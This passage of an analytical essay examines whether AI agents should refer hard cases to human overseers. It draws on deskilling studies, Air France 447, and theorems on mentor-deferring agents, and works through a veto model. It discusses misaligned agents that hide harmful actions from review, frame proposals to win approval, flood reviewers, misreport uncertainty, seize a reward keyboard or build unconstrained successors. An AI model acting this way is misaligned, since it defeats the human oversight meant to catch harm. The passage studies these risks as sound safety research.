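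Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available, so a slow response does not always mean that the driver could not have responded faster. Only five of the studies used real cars. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warn against relying on the average in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), because individual drivers could be much slower and collisions come from these outliers. They also point out that the analysis measured how long drivers took but not how well they drove afterwards, so a driver who swerved into the next lane after two seconds would still have a good take-over time.

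Alerts help people respond sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that an alert saved 0.58 seconds on average, and the later *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with a 64.7 percent reduction in response time. But people still have to find out what is wrong after an alert. A driver can learn a good deal from one look at the road, while the engineer has to work out what is happening inside a closed vessel.

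Bainbridge would let a person handle a failure if the process can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process. The engineer would have no time to judge a failure this fast if a referral rule sent it to her, however skilled she is.

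### Missing history

Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge explains that, besides taking in readings, they were predicting what the process would do next and deciding how they would respond. An engineer whom the agent wakes at night has had no chance to do this.

The agent's own corrections can also hide how a problem developed. Automatic control counteracts changes in a process, so a fault may not show until the controller can no longer compensate for it. Suppose a side reaction had been heating the reactor all evening and the agent had kept increasing the cooling. The temperature would have stayed flat, and an engineer who saw only this and the rising pressure might take the flat temperature as evidence that the pressure sensor was faulty.

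The crash of Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, on 1 June 2009, shows how lack of practice, time and history can combine. The captain had left the cockpit to rest when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. A lasting stall warning began 46 seconds later, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft had already stalled. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board, as OHS Online's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports.

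At first, the pilots needed to make only moderate corrections to stop the aircraft from rolling, and the flight controls would have kept it practically level. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. BEA, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes this reaction to startle and emotional shock. Neither co-pilot had trained for manual flight at high altitude. The captain had been away during these events, and when he came back he could not question his colleagues properly because the aircraft was falling and they were under stress. More experience would not have told him what he had missed.

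This autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable data, whereas a more capable agent might refer a case it could have handled. A single accident is also weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But when the BEA examined other flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising, it found that their crews, like the pilots of flight 447, had not applied the emergency manoeuvre.

### The agent's choice of briefing

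An overseer who gets a short summary also depends on what the agent puts in it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a thought experiment named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov doubts the warning and has decided not to report it. An AI system offers advice, and he asks it for documents about computer malfunctions. He has a few minutes, and the AI can begin with one of two introductory texts. If he reads text A, he will warn his superiors and may set off a nuclear war. If he reads text B, he won't. If the AI says it cannot answer, he will also warn them, because the conversation will have disturbed his reasoning, although he would not have warned them if the AI had never spoken.

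Petrov makes the decision in every version, but the AI can knowingly determine what he decides. One reply to Armstrong is that the AI should choose the text by qualities Petrov values, such as accuracy and brevity, without considering which decision it will lead to. Armstrong doubts that such preferences always settle the choice, and thinks the AI may have to impose something on Petrov. Choosing this way would stop the AI from deliberately steering Petrov. But if both texts are equally accurate and brief, his decision and its accuracy still depend on which one he reads.

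The same can happen at the plant without any dishonesty. A summary that opens with "temperature normal" suggests a sensor fault, and one that opens with "pressure still rising" suggests gas, though both statements are true. If the emphasis reflects the agent's own view and the engineer always follows it, she is in effect copying the agent's answer. How strongly a briefing influences an overseer has to be tested, but people readily adopted wrong suggestions in the experiment with GPT-5-mini.

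On Flight 447, the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to move the nose, disappeared and then came back shortly before the lasting stall warning. It showed a command to raise the nose when the pilots needed to lower it. BEA thinks the display probably influenced the pilot and made the stall warning seem less credible. Bainbridge had raised a related concern about displays so clear that operators hardly have to think about the information. People remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, so the engineer may read an excellent summary and answer tonight's question but learn little that helps her with the next one.

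### How rarity compounds selection

As the agent improves, it takes over the easier referrals, so the remaining ones are harder and less frequent. Selection lowers h*, and the lack of practice raises d. In the invented example below, the agent is right on 55 percent of the cases it refers, before and after an upgrade.

| | Before upgrade | After upgrade |
|---|---:|---:|
| Referrals per 1,000 decisions | 100 | 10 |
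| Practised engineer's accuracy on them | 70% | 55% |
| Accuracy lost to the arrangement | 5 points | 15 points |
| Actual engineer's accuracy | 65% | 40% |
| Change in correct decisions per 100 referrals, before the cost of asking | +10 | −15 |

Correct decisions fall by 25 per hundred, 15 because of selection and ten because of the arrangement. A practised engineer would have done as well as the agent on the remaining cases.

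The comparison rule, which refers a case only when the overseer's advantage exceeds the burden of asking, can make this worse. Suppose the agent is right on 80 percent of handwritten notes and a practised engineer on 90 percent, and the burden of asking her is set at five percentage points. Her ten-point advantage justifies asking. But if most of the logbook becomes digital and she sees so few handwritten notes that her accuracy slips to 84 percent, her advantage falls to four points. The agent then stops referring notes to her, and she loses what practice she had left. If the agent relies on her old record instead, it keeps asking, but she is right less often than that record suggests.

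Rare referrals also affect later generations of overseers. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. Managers might therefore see good results from a plant's first overseers and wrongly conclude that the arrangement will keep working after they retire.

### How far drills restore performance

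Simulators can supply some of the missing practice. Bainbridge thought that a very simple one could teach how a process basically behaves, while fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. With frequent practice, a well-rehearsed response can also buy time when a failure is too fast for careful thought but not too fast for a person to act. (She would also let operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, and sending an overseer some routine cases would serve a similar purpose.)

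The driving studies suggest how much a single rehearsal helps. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over more than one second faster the second time than the first, a large improvement given the overall average of 2.72 seconds. Part of the improvement may have come from expecting the event, since drivers who could anticipate an alert were about half a second faster in the few studies that tested this. The second takeover came in the same session or repeated the same scenario, so the result doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a different emergency.

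The co-pilots of flight 447 had practised a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier. In that exercise the readings disagreed but no warning messages appeared, whereas the real failure produced many. BEA thinks this difference may explain why they did not connect what they saw with the procedure they had learned. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. BEA concluded that the training did not suit the situation they met because it could not reproduce the variety of possible failures or the surprise. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, BEA recommended training pilots to work together when events surprise them.

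In medicine, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

A drill can raise the engineer's accuracy on faults that its designers anticipated. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so for those Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies and practising problem-solving with the information available. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training one.

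## Guarantees for agents that defer to a mentor

An engineer who is out of practice, short of time and new to a case may still be good enough, depending on what the agent needs from her. Several researchers have proved theorems about agents that ask for help. These theorems model the overseer as a mentor, a policy that picks the action whenever the agent asks. They set upper limits on how much harm the agent does and how often it asks, and they require less of the mentor than the argument about referral does.

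The theorems deal with mistakes that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent faces two buttons it knows nothing about. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that learns only by trial can't guarantee a good result, because it has to press a button to find out where it leads. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that fatal mistakes, or "traps", are possible and lets the agent ask for help.

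### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent for environments where the same situation may never occur twice. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It holds many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about the effects of its actions, and updates its belief in each one as it gets evidence.

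To judge a plan, the agent selects world-models, starting with the most credible, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then calculates the plan's value under each selected model, which is the expected future reward with later rewards counting for less. The plan's score is the lowest of these values, and the agent prefers the plan with the highest score.

Suppose that on the night of the strange pressure reading, the plant agent assigns a 70 percent probability to a faulty sensor, 20 percent to a slow gas build-up that the vessel can withstand, and 8 percent to a reaction that will burst the vessel.

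| Plan | Faulty sensor | Slow build-up | Burst | Score if β = 0.8 | Score if β = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Dump the batch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When β is 0.8, the first two hypotheses are enough, so the agent ignores the burst and carries on. When β is 0.95, it needs all three, so it dumps the batch. An agent that averaged over its beliefs would carry on.

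The agent also has beliefs about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its belief in each. Let X be the value of letting that mentor act in that world, Y the score of the agent's own best plan, and Z a random positive number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent asks if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

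In the example with β at 0.95, Y is 0.4. If the agent draws the faulty sensor and a mentor who would carry on, X is 0.9, so the agent asks the mentor when Z is below 0.5, which happens one time in four. If every plan had a score of zero, it would ask every time. So this agent handles many dangers through its own caution. It asks when the mentor may know something better, or when it can find no plan that is safe in all the worlds it considers.

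Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event can be anything that a program could recognise from the agent's history within a given limit on computation, such as venting toxic gas over the town. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or tell it that the event is bad. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

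1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the agent's initial belief in one particular world-model, which matches the real world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can favour the true world-model over this one. So if β is close enough to 1, this world-model probably stays among those the agent considers, in which case any plan that would immediately cause E scores zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, asks the mentor.

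The result covers the agent's whole life, but it can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Having the mentor choose every action for a long initial period would help, because the agent would start work with more belief in the true world-model and its gloomy copy.

Pessimism may also protect against some mistakes about goals. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. The evidence fits two hypotheses, that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction and that it depends on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary agent might try to seize the keyboard to test the second. A pessimistic agent that takes both seriously would expect seizing the keyboard to displease the operators, so it would rate the plan poorly. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and inconclusive.

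### Much to lose and little to gain

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without a set of worst cases. The true rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees trying something new as risking a large loss for a small gain.

Let V be the value the agent expects from its own best plan, averaged over all its world-models. It hands the next action to a mentor whenever

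V ≤ −1

If the agent assigns probability p to receiving the worst reward forever, V is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so the agent defers to the mentor once p reaches 2/(L + 1). When L is 999, that threshold is 1 in 500.

Each time the feared loss fails to arrive, the agent loses some belief in the world-models that predicted it. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to show that the expected number of such handovers, over an unlimited lifetime, is at most

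L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much the agent values the next step's reward relative to this one's, and w is now its initial belief in the true world-model. With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and w at one in a million, the limit is about 1.4 million handovers. At one decision a minute, that is more than two and a half years of work for the mentor, though the actual number could be far lower.

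The safety result depends on how hard the event is to recognise. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether the event E has just happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event, the agent's own policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. A single precedent may not be enough to free the agent either. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, mentors have to cause E at least 36 times before the agent can cause it by itself.

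Each extra bit in an event's recogniser doubles both the L that safety requires and the limit on handovers. A recogniser of 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of text, requires an L of at least 10^30. The agent may ask less often than the limit allows, but the limit is then larger than the number of decisions any plant will make, so it is no use for estimating the mentor's workload.

### Copying answers from similar cases

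Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use world-models. They consider an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe. Its overall chance of doing so is the product of its chances on each decision, so an agent that is 99.99 percent safe on each decision has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 of them. The total risk across all decisions therefore has to shrink, not just the average risk per decision.

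Their first result concerns mentors whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. With such a mentor, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. To do better, the agent needs a mentor whose policy is simple enough to learn. It also needs to be able to reuse an answer in a similar situation, which the researchers call local generalisation.

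Let m(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in that state. Local generalisation requires that for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ λ · distance(s, s′)

for some constant λ. If the engineer approved a valve setting at a pressure of 4.0 bar, using it at 4.1 bar should be almost as safe as asking her again. The assumption would fail if a seal gave way at 4.05 bar, unless the agent's measure of distance put the two pressures far apart.

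The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time. Before taking the action this algorithm proposes, it looks at past states where it asked the mentor about an unfamiliar case and the mentor chose that same action. If even the most similar of these is too different from the current state, the agent asks the mentor what to do. It also asks about some familiar cases at random, so that the algorithm keeps learning.

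The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also perform well. It measures regret, the expected reward of the mentor minus that of the agent when both start from the same state and then go their own ways. For T decisions, with a state that takes n numbers to describe, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly no faster than

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

The exponent is below 1, so as T grows, the agent asks about a shrinking share of its decisions and its average regret falls to zero, though the decline can be very slow. Ignoring constants, over a million decisions the agent may ask roughly 32,000 questions if one number describes the state, 530,000 if it takes ten, and 930,000 if it takes a hundred, which may well be the number of sensors in a reactor. The researchers describe the growth for large n as only barely slower than time, and suggest that starting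 with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### What the mentor has to be good at

None of these results requires the mentor to judge better than the agent. Cohen and Hutter's theorem rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor never causes it, and Ebtekar and Cohen require the same of every mentor their agent can call on. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but prove only that the agent does nearly as well as she does. If she runs the plant with a 5 percent chance of a burst, an agent that matches her may run it with about the same risk.

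According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Suppose the engineer dumps nearly every doubtful batch, but one night in twenty she recognises the fault and saves the batch. She wastes many batches but never bursts a vessel. Under Kosoy's assumptions, an agent with such a mentor can approach the best possible performance, well above hers. The proof covers a finite number of possible worlds, each with a finite number of states, so the agent can eventually ask about every state. It may not apply to a plant, which may never be in exactly the same state twice.

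This partly answers premise 4, that referral helps only to the extent that the overseer judges the referred cases better than the agent. In the earlier example, the engineer misjudges 45 of 100 strange pressure readings and the agent only 30. The theorems concern whether any of her 45 errors destroys the plant. If she dumps the batch whenever she is unsure, she can be wrong 45 times without causing a burst. An overseer may need much less knowledge to avoid the worst outcome than to find the best one.

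Mentoring an agent may also take less knowledge than recognising danger. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent's mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas a human who blocks catastrophic actions has to recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter similarly observe that a person may fail to see that a long sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out herself, because it is too complicated to hit on by accident. For example, an engineer can run a reactor safely for thirty years without knowing which sequence of forty valve settings would wreck it.

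However, the assumption has to hold at the time the agent asks for help. In all these models, nothing changes until the mentor has chosen, so she is never too late. Plaut and colleagues treat her answer as depending only on the present state, so their model cannot represent a mentor who gets worse without practice. Cohen and Hutter let her policy depend on everything that has happened so far, so their theorem covers an engineer who loses her skill. But to rule out a catastrophe at the plant, we would have to assume that she would not cause one even after months without a difficult case.

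### States that no human would have reached

A bigger difficulty is that the mentor has to take over from whatever state the agent has reached. Suppose the plant agent discovers that an unusual combination of temperature, feed rate and cooling raises the yield. No engineer would run the reactor this way, but the agent gets there in forty small steps, each of which an engineer might have taken. Then the pressure climbs and the agent asks for help. The engineer opens the vent, which has been safe in every state that she or her colleagues have brought a reactor to. This time, foam has filled the vent line. The foam hardens on contact with air and blocks the line, and the vessel bursts.

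The theorem still holds because the mentor, an engineer, took the last action, but the assumption that she would never cause a burst failed. Her record gave good grounds for that assumption, but it included only states that people had created. Her inability to find a complicated series of steps to disaster no longer protects the plant once the agent has taken most of those steps for her.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their guarantee depends on mentors never causing a bad event, and they call for research into whether this is realistic when each mentor "inherits the past actions of other policies". In their extreme example, the agent might build a successor without golden handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

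Cohen and Hutter prove that, under a condition on how hard the mentor's policy is to compute, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. But the result permits an action she would take one time in ten, and so it permits forty such actions in a row, which she would take with probability 10^−40. In their example of how an agent can drift away from its mentor, she tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer can eventually tell the two apart. This drift is harmless and raises the reward, but in a reactor, a long run of slightly better choices can lead to a state in which nobody has tested the mentor's habits.

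In theory, more pessimism can solve this. In an online summary of Cohen and Hutter, Cohen notes that "taking an action that eventually causes E", with at least some given probability, is itself an event. The theorem applies to that event too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably avoid being the first to bring the reactor into a state where the engineer's usual response is fatal. But he adds that this event may be harder to compute than E. A simple program can recognise a burst from the pressure readings. A program that recognises when the engineer is about to cause one has to predict both the chemistry and the engineer. If that program is 1,000 bits longer, the golden handcuffs require an L about 10^301 times as large.

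Plaut and colleagues deal with inherited states more directly, by splitting regret into two parts:

regret = (mentor's reward on her own path − reward of her actions in the agent's states) + (reward of her actions in the agent's states − agent's reward)

Suppose the engineer would earn 95 points by running the plant herself, her actions would earn 60 in the states the agent reaches, and the agent earns 58. Total regret is 37 points, of which 35 come from the agent reaching worse states and two from its choices within them. Comparing the agent and the engineer in the same states, as the 2024 paper did, leaves out the 35. The 2025 paper proves that both parts of the regret grow more slowly than time. Under its assumptions, the agent's states stay close enough to the mentor's that its past actions reduce its score only slightly.

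The agent achieves this by copying the mentor. It learns only from her answers and never observes a reward, so it has little basis for acting differently from her. But a company that buys an agent because it runs a plant better than people do wants it to act differently. The more often it does, the less one can infer from the mentor's record about how safely she will act when the agent defers to her.

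### Rarer questions and missed discoveries

As the agent's safety questions become rarer, they also become more unusual. Under the rule that Plaut and colleagues propose, the agent asks only about readings far enough from past cases, so once the engineer has answered questions across the normal range, only a reading outside it can prompt another. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that would stop at exactly the current moment in the agent's history. A short program can stop at the first occurrence of a simple event, but stopping at the 5,000th usually takes a longer one. The questions that remain after years of work are therefore about things nobody has seen, which matches the first premise of the argument about referral. These are also the questions for which there is least evidence that the assumption about the mentor holds.

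Both agents also consult the mentor at random times in order to learn, which would give the engineer some of the routine practice she otherwise loses. In Ebtekar and Cohen's main performance theorem, the agent starts a random consultation at step t with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor then stays in control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ at 0.99, the mentor would still make about 70 percent of the decisions after a million steps, which is nearly two years at one decision a minute. The mentor's share would fall to about 4 percent only after a trillion steps. This schedule would keep the engineer in practice, but the agent would save her less than half the work in those two years. If a developer shortened the schedule to save more of her time, the proof would no longer apply and she would get less practice.

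An agent must also notice that a case is new. Plaut and colleagues' method requires exact distances between states, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Practice is far from this, as Plaut describes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. He and his collaborators used CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always had a coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor who knew the real goal.

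The two best rules for asking were simple. The first had the agent ask when it gave no action a high probability. The second had it ask with a small fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to ask at some point the longer a level took. More sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut notes that the second rule worked only because running to the wall did no harm, so the agent could safely ask late. He also accepts that an agent with the wrong goals might misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. He intends the approach as part of training an agent to be safe, not as a way to detect an unsafe one.

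Even a perfect novelty detector can't distinguish good novelty from bad. If the plant agent devised a cooling schedule that would halve the energy bill but was unlike anything an engineer had tried, pessimism would count against it just as it counts against a gas release. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent won't achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond any mentor's ability. They suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can formally verify their safety. Such a mentor might be another AI system, and the plant would then no longer rely on the engineer.

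Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about ordinary improvements. They expect that people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain, and that an agent with β at 0.99 could exploit these. But the 99 percent guarantee in the earlier example needed a β of 0.99999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain. In his summary of the paper, Cohen says he is unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could confidently call safe. The exact agent needs far too much computation, and he doubts whether anyone can build a practical approximation that keeps the safety results. He suggests training an adversary to look for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad.

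Commenting on that summary, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that avoiding drastic actions in new situations might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, a point he thought was underrated. He also warned that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor. An agent that refers every decision makes no selection, so the engineer would again face the plant's ordinary mix of cases, but the agent would be useless to the plant.

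## When a less accurate overseer still makes the outcome safer

Many agents propose an action and ask the overseer whether they may take it. She then has a veto, meaning she can block the action but can't choose another. Premise 4, that referral helps only if she judges the referred cases better than the agent does, weights all errors equally. But blocking a harmless action may waste an hour, while letting a harmful one through may destroy the plant, so an overseer may help even if she errs much more often than the agent.

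### What a veto is worth

Suppose a proposed action is harmful with probability p. It does harm H if it is harmful and brings benefit B if it is good, and asking costs c. The overseer blocks harmful proposals at rate s and good ones at rate f. If a blocked action brings neither harm nor benefit, the average results are

Agent always acts: (1 − p)B − pH

Overseer has a veto: (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)H − c

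Subtracting one from the other gives

gain from the veto = psH − (1 − p)fB − c

Here psH is the harm she prevents and (1 − p)fB is the benefit she loses. If H and B both equal 1, subtracting the second from the first gives the earlier count of mistakes corrected minus right answers spoiled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise requires effective oversight to reduce both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

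Some of this gain takes no judgment at all. A device that blocked proposals by lottery at rate f, without asking anybody, would gain f(pH − (1 − p)B). The overseer's edge over the lottery is

p(s − f)H − c

Her gain therefore comes partly from stopping proposals and partly from telling good ones from bad, and only the second needs human insight. The table separates the two for p = 0.02, B = 10 and c = 1. The weaker overseer has s = 0.6 and f = 0.4, and the stronger has s = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

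| Harm H | Policy | From stopping | From telling good from bad | Cost of asking | Total gain |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1000 | Block everything | 10.20 | 0 | 0 | 10.20 |
| 1000 | Weaker overseer | 4.08 | 4.00 | −1 | 7.08 |
| 1000 | Stronger overseer | 2.04 | 14.00 | −1 | 15.04 |
| 300 | Block everything | −3.80 | 0 | 0 | −3.80 |
| 300 | Weaker overseer | −1.52 | 1.20 | −1 | −1.32 |
| 300 | Stronger overseer | −0.76 | 4.20 | −1 | 2.44 |

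The agent's proposals are good 98 percent of the time, and the weaker overseer judges 60 percent of them correctly. In every hundred proposals, she blocks about 39 good ones and one harmful one. When H is 1000, she still adds 7.08 per proposal, so premise 4 is false as stated.

But a rule that forbade the action would add 10.2. The weaker overseer does better than both the ban and the unsupervised agent only when H is between 410 and 610. For the stronger overseer, the range is about 164 to 3,420. At very high stakes, people need far more insight to approve an action than to refuse it. If H were a million, even an overseer who blocked only a fifth of good proposals would have to miss fewer than one harmful proposal in 2,900 for consulting them to be better than banning the action.

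A rule that refers dangerous cases raises p and H, which makes stopping more valuable, even if the same cases narrow the gap between s and f. The overseer may therefore make these cases much safer while contributing very little judgment.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives a rough estimate of s for ordinary users. People who approved an agent's actions one at a time blocked about 60 percent of those that overreached (they let through 96 of 238). They still allowed most of the actions the task required, which suggests that f was well below 0.4. If f was 0.05, their veto would gain 2.11 per proposal at H = 300, while the weaker overseer's veto would lose 1.32.

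Other participants wrote permission rules beforehand, and those rules referred some actions to them for approval. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions referred to them, or two-thirds. This shows how far s can differ between the cases a rule refers and the cases people see without one. It does not show that writing rules made participants careless, because the rules had already determined which actions they saw.

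The two rates can also be equal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. An overseer who approves everything has s = f = 0, so the veto gains nothing and may still take time. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. If an overseer can't tell what she is approving, s equals f, and she does no better than the lottery.

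### When doing nothing is the harm

The formula assumes that blocking an action leaves things as they were. But suppose gas is building up in a vessel and the agent proposes to dump the batch. If the engineer blocks the proposal, the vessel may burst. The benefit of a good proposal then includes preventing that disaster, so B may be as large as H.

With B and H both at 1000 and the other figures unchanged, the weaker overseer loses 381 per proposal and the stronger one loses 179. The stronger one still recognises nine in ten harmful proposals, but she loses overall because 98 percent of proposals are good and she blocks a fifth of those. If the danger grows while she thinks, c also rises.

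In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) similarly argues in general terms that an agent can satisfy the usual requirements of corrigibility and still leave people worse off on average. To guarantee a net benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever her information favours doing so, and that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. The second assumption fails in an emergency like this one, and the first may fail when the engineer is tired.

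A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing what happens after a block. At the plant, the agent could treat dumping the batch as the fallback and ask permission to carry on. If the engineer refuses or doesn't answer, the plant loses the batch but keeps the vessel. This works because the reactor has a fairly safe state to fall back to, which an aircraft in flight does not.

The number of good proposals the overseer blocks also depends on when the agent asks. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human can't see what the AI sees, but she can learn something from being asked. If the AI asks only when its proposal is likely to be bad for her, she can safely block the proposal. If it also asks when its proposal is good, she learns nothing from the question and has to either let every proposal through or block the good ones with the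 bad. An agent that asks more often as a precaution can therefore make her veto less useful.

### An agent with the wrong goals

So far, we have treated harmful proposals as honest mistakes. Suppose instead that the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the agent has the wrong goals, in which case half its proposals would be harmful. The probability p that a proposal is harmful then rises from 0.02 to 0.044. At H = 300, consulting the weaker overseer now produces a gain of 3.10 instead of a loss of 1.32, and the gain from consulting the stronger one rises from 2.44 to 8.97. A ban would gain 3.64, so the weaker overseer is still not the best option, but consulting her is now much better than letting the agent act alone.

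An agent that makes honest mistakes may catch some of them by checking its work. But if an agent has the wrong goals, it proposes harmful actions because they serve those goals, and it would approve them on review for the same reason. Its accuracy on ordinary decisions is therefore weak evidence that it would catch harmful ones.

A weaker judge can then be worth more than her accuracy suggests. Suppose the plant could instead use a second AI system that blocks only 1 percent of good proposals but shares most of the agent's flaw, so it blocks only 10 percent of harmful ones. This system judges 95 percent of proposals correctly, and using it gains the plant 1.2 per proposal, even if asking it costs nothing. The weaker engineer judges only 60 percent correctly, but using her gains the plant 3.10 per proposal after subtracting the cost of asking.

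In general, let b(x) be the chance that the agent proposes something harmful in case x, and m(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss it. The share of cases in which harm gets through is

E[b · m] = E[b] · E[m] + Cov(b, m)

The covariance between b and m is positive if the reviewer tends to miss harm in the cases where the agent proposes it. If b, the rate at which the agent proposes harm, averages 4.4 percent and m, the rate at which the reviewer misses it, averages 5 percent, and the two are unrelated, harm gets through in about 0.2 percent of cases. If the reviewer instead misses nine in ten of the agent's harmful proposals, harm gets through in about 4 percent of cases, even though m still averages 5 percent.

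*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) bases its case for outside review of AI-written software on a covariance of this kind, but concedes that the independent reviewers it calls for need not be human. Programmers working separately also make the same mistakes, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Even where a person's blind spots differ from the machine's, a badly organised review easily removes the difference. An engineer who reads the agent's analysis before forming her own view may miss whatever the agent left out.

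AI reviewers may be losing what independence they have. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for their accuracy. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend has continued, replacing the engineer with a better model could raise the reviewer's accuracy and still let more of the agent's harmful proposals through.

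Her own independence is worth less if she misjudges it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who, like the radiologists Moehring described, counts the evidence she shares with an AI twice. Let τ_0, τ_H and τ_A be the precision (one divided by the variance) of what she believed beforehand, of her own evidence and of the AI's, and let T be their sum. Her average squared error is

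1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where λ measures how far the two sources overlap. If τ_0 and τ_H are 1 and τ_A is 2, her error is 0.25 with no overlap, compared with 0.33 for the AI alone. Once λ exceeds one third, the AI does better without her.

But an agent with the wrong goals may not refer honestly. Suppose it refers only one in ten of the harmful actions that serve its goals and takes the rest without asking. The weaker overseer's gain of 3.10 then becomes a loss of about 0.9, and the stronger one's gain falls from 8.97 to 2.9. The agent could also describe a harmful action in a way that gets the overseer to approve it, or ask so often that the overseer stops reading. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind already expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

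If the vent opened only with the engineer's key, the agent would have to ask her before venting, but it wouldn't have to give its reason for venting. Because her errors are independent of the agent's, her review can protect the plant, but only if the proposal reaches her in a form she can judge. It would be better if the agent had its own reason to ask.

### The off-switch game

The best-known attempt to supply such a reason is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action has utility U for her, which may be negative, and switching off has utility zero. Only she knows U, but the robot's goal is to maximize her utility.

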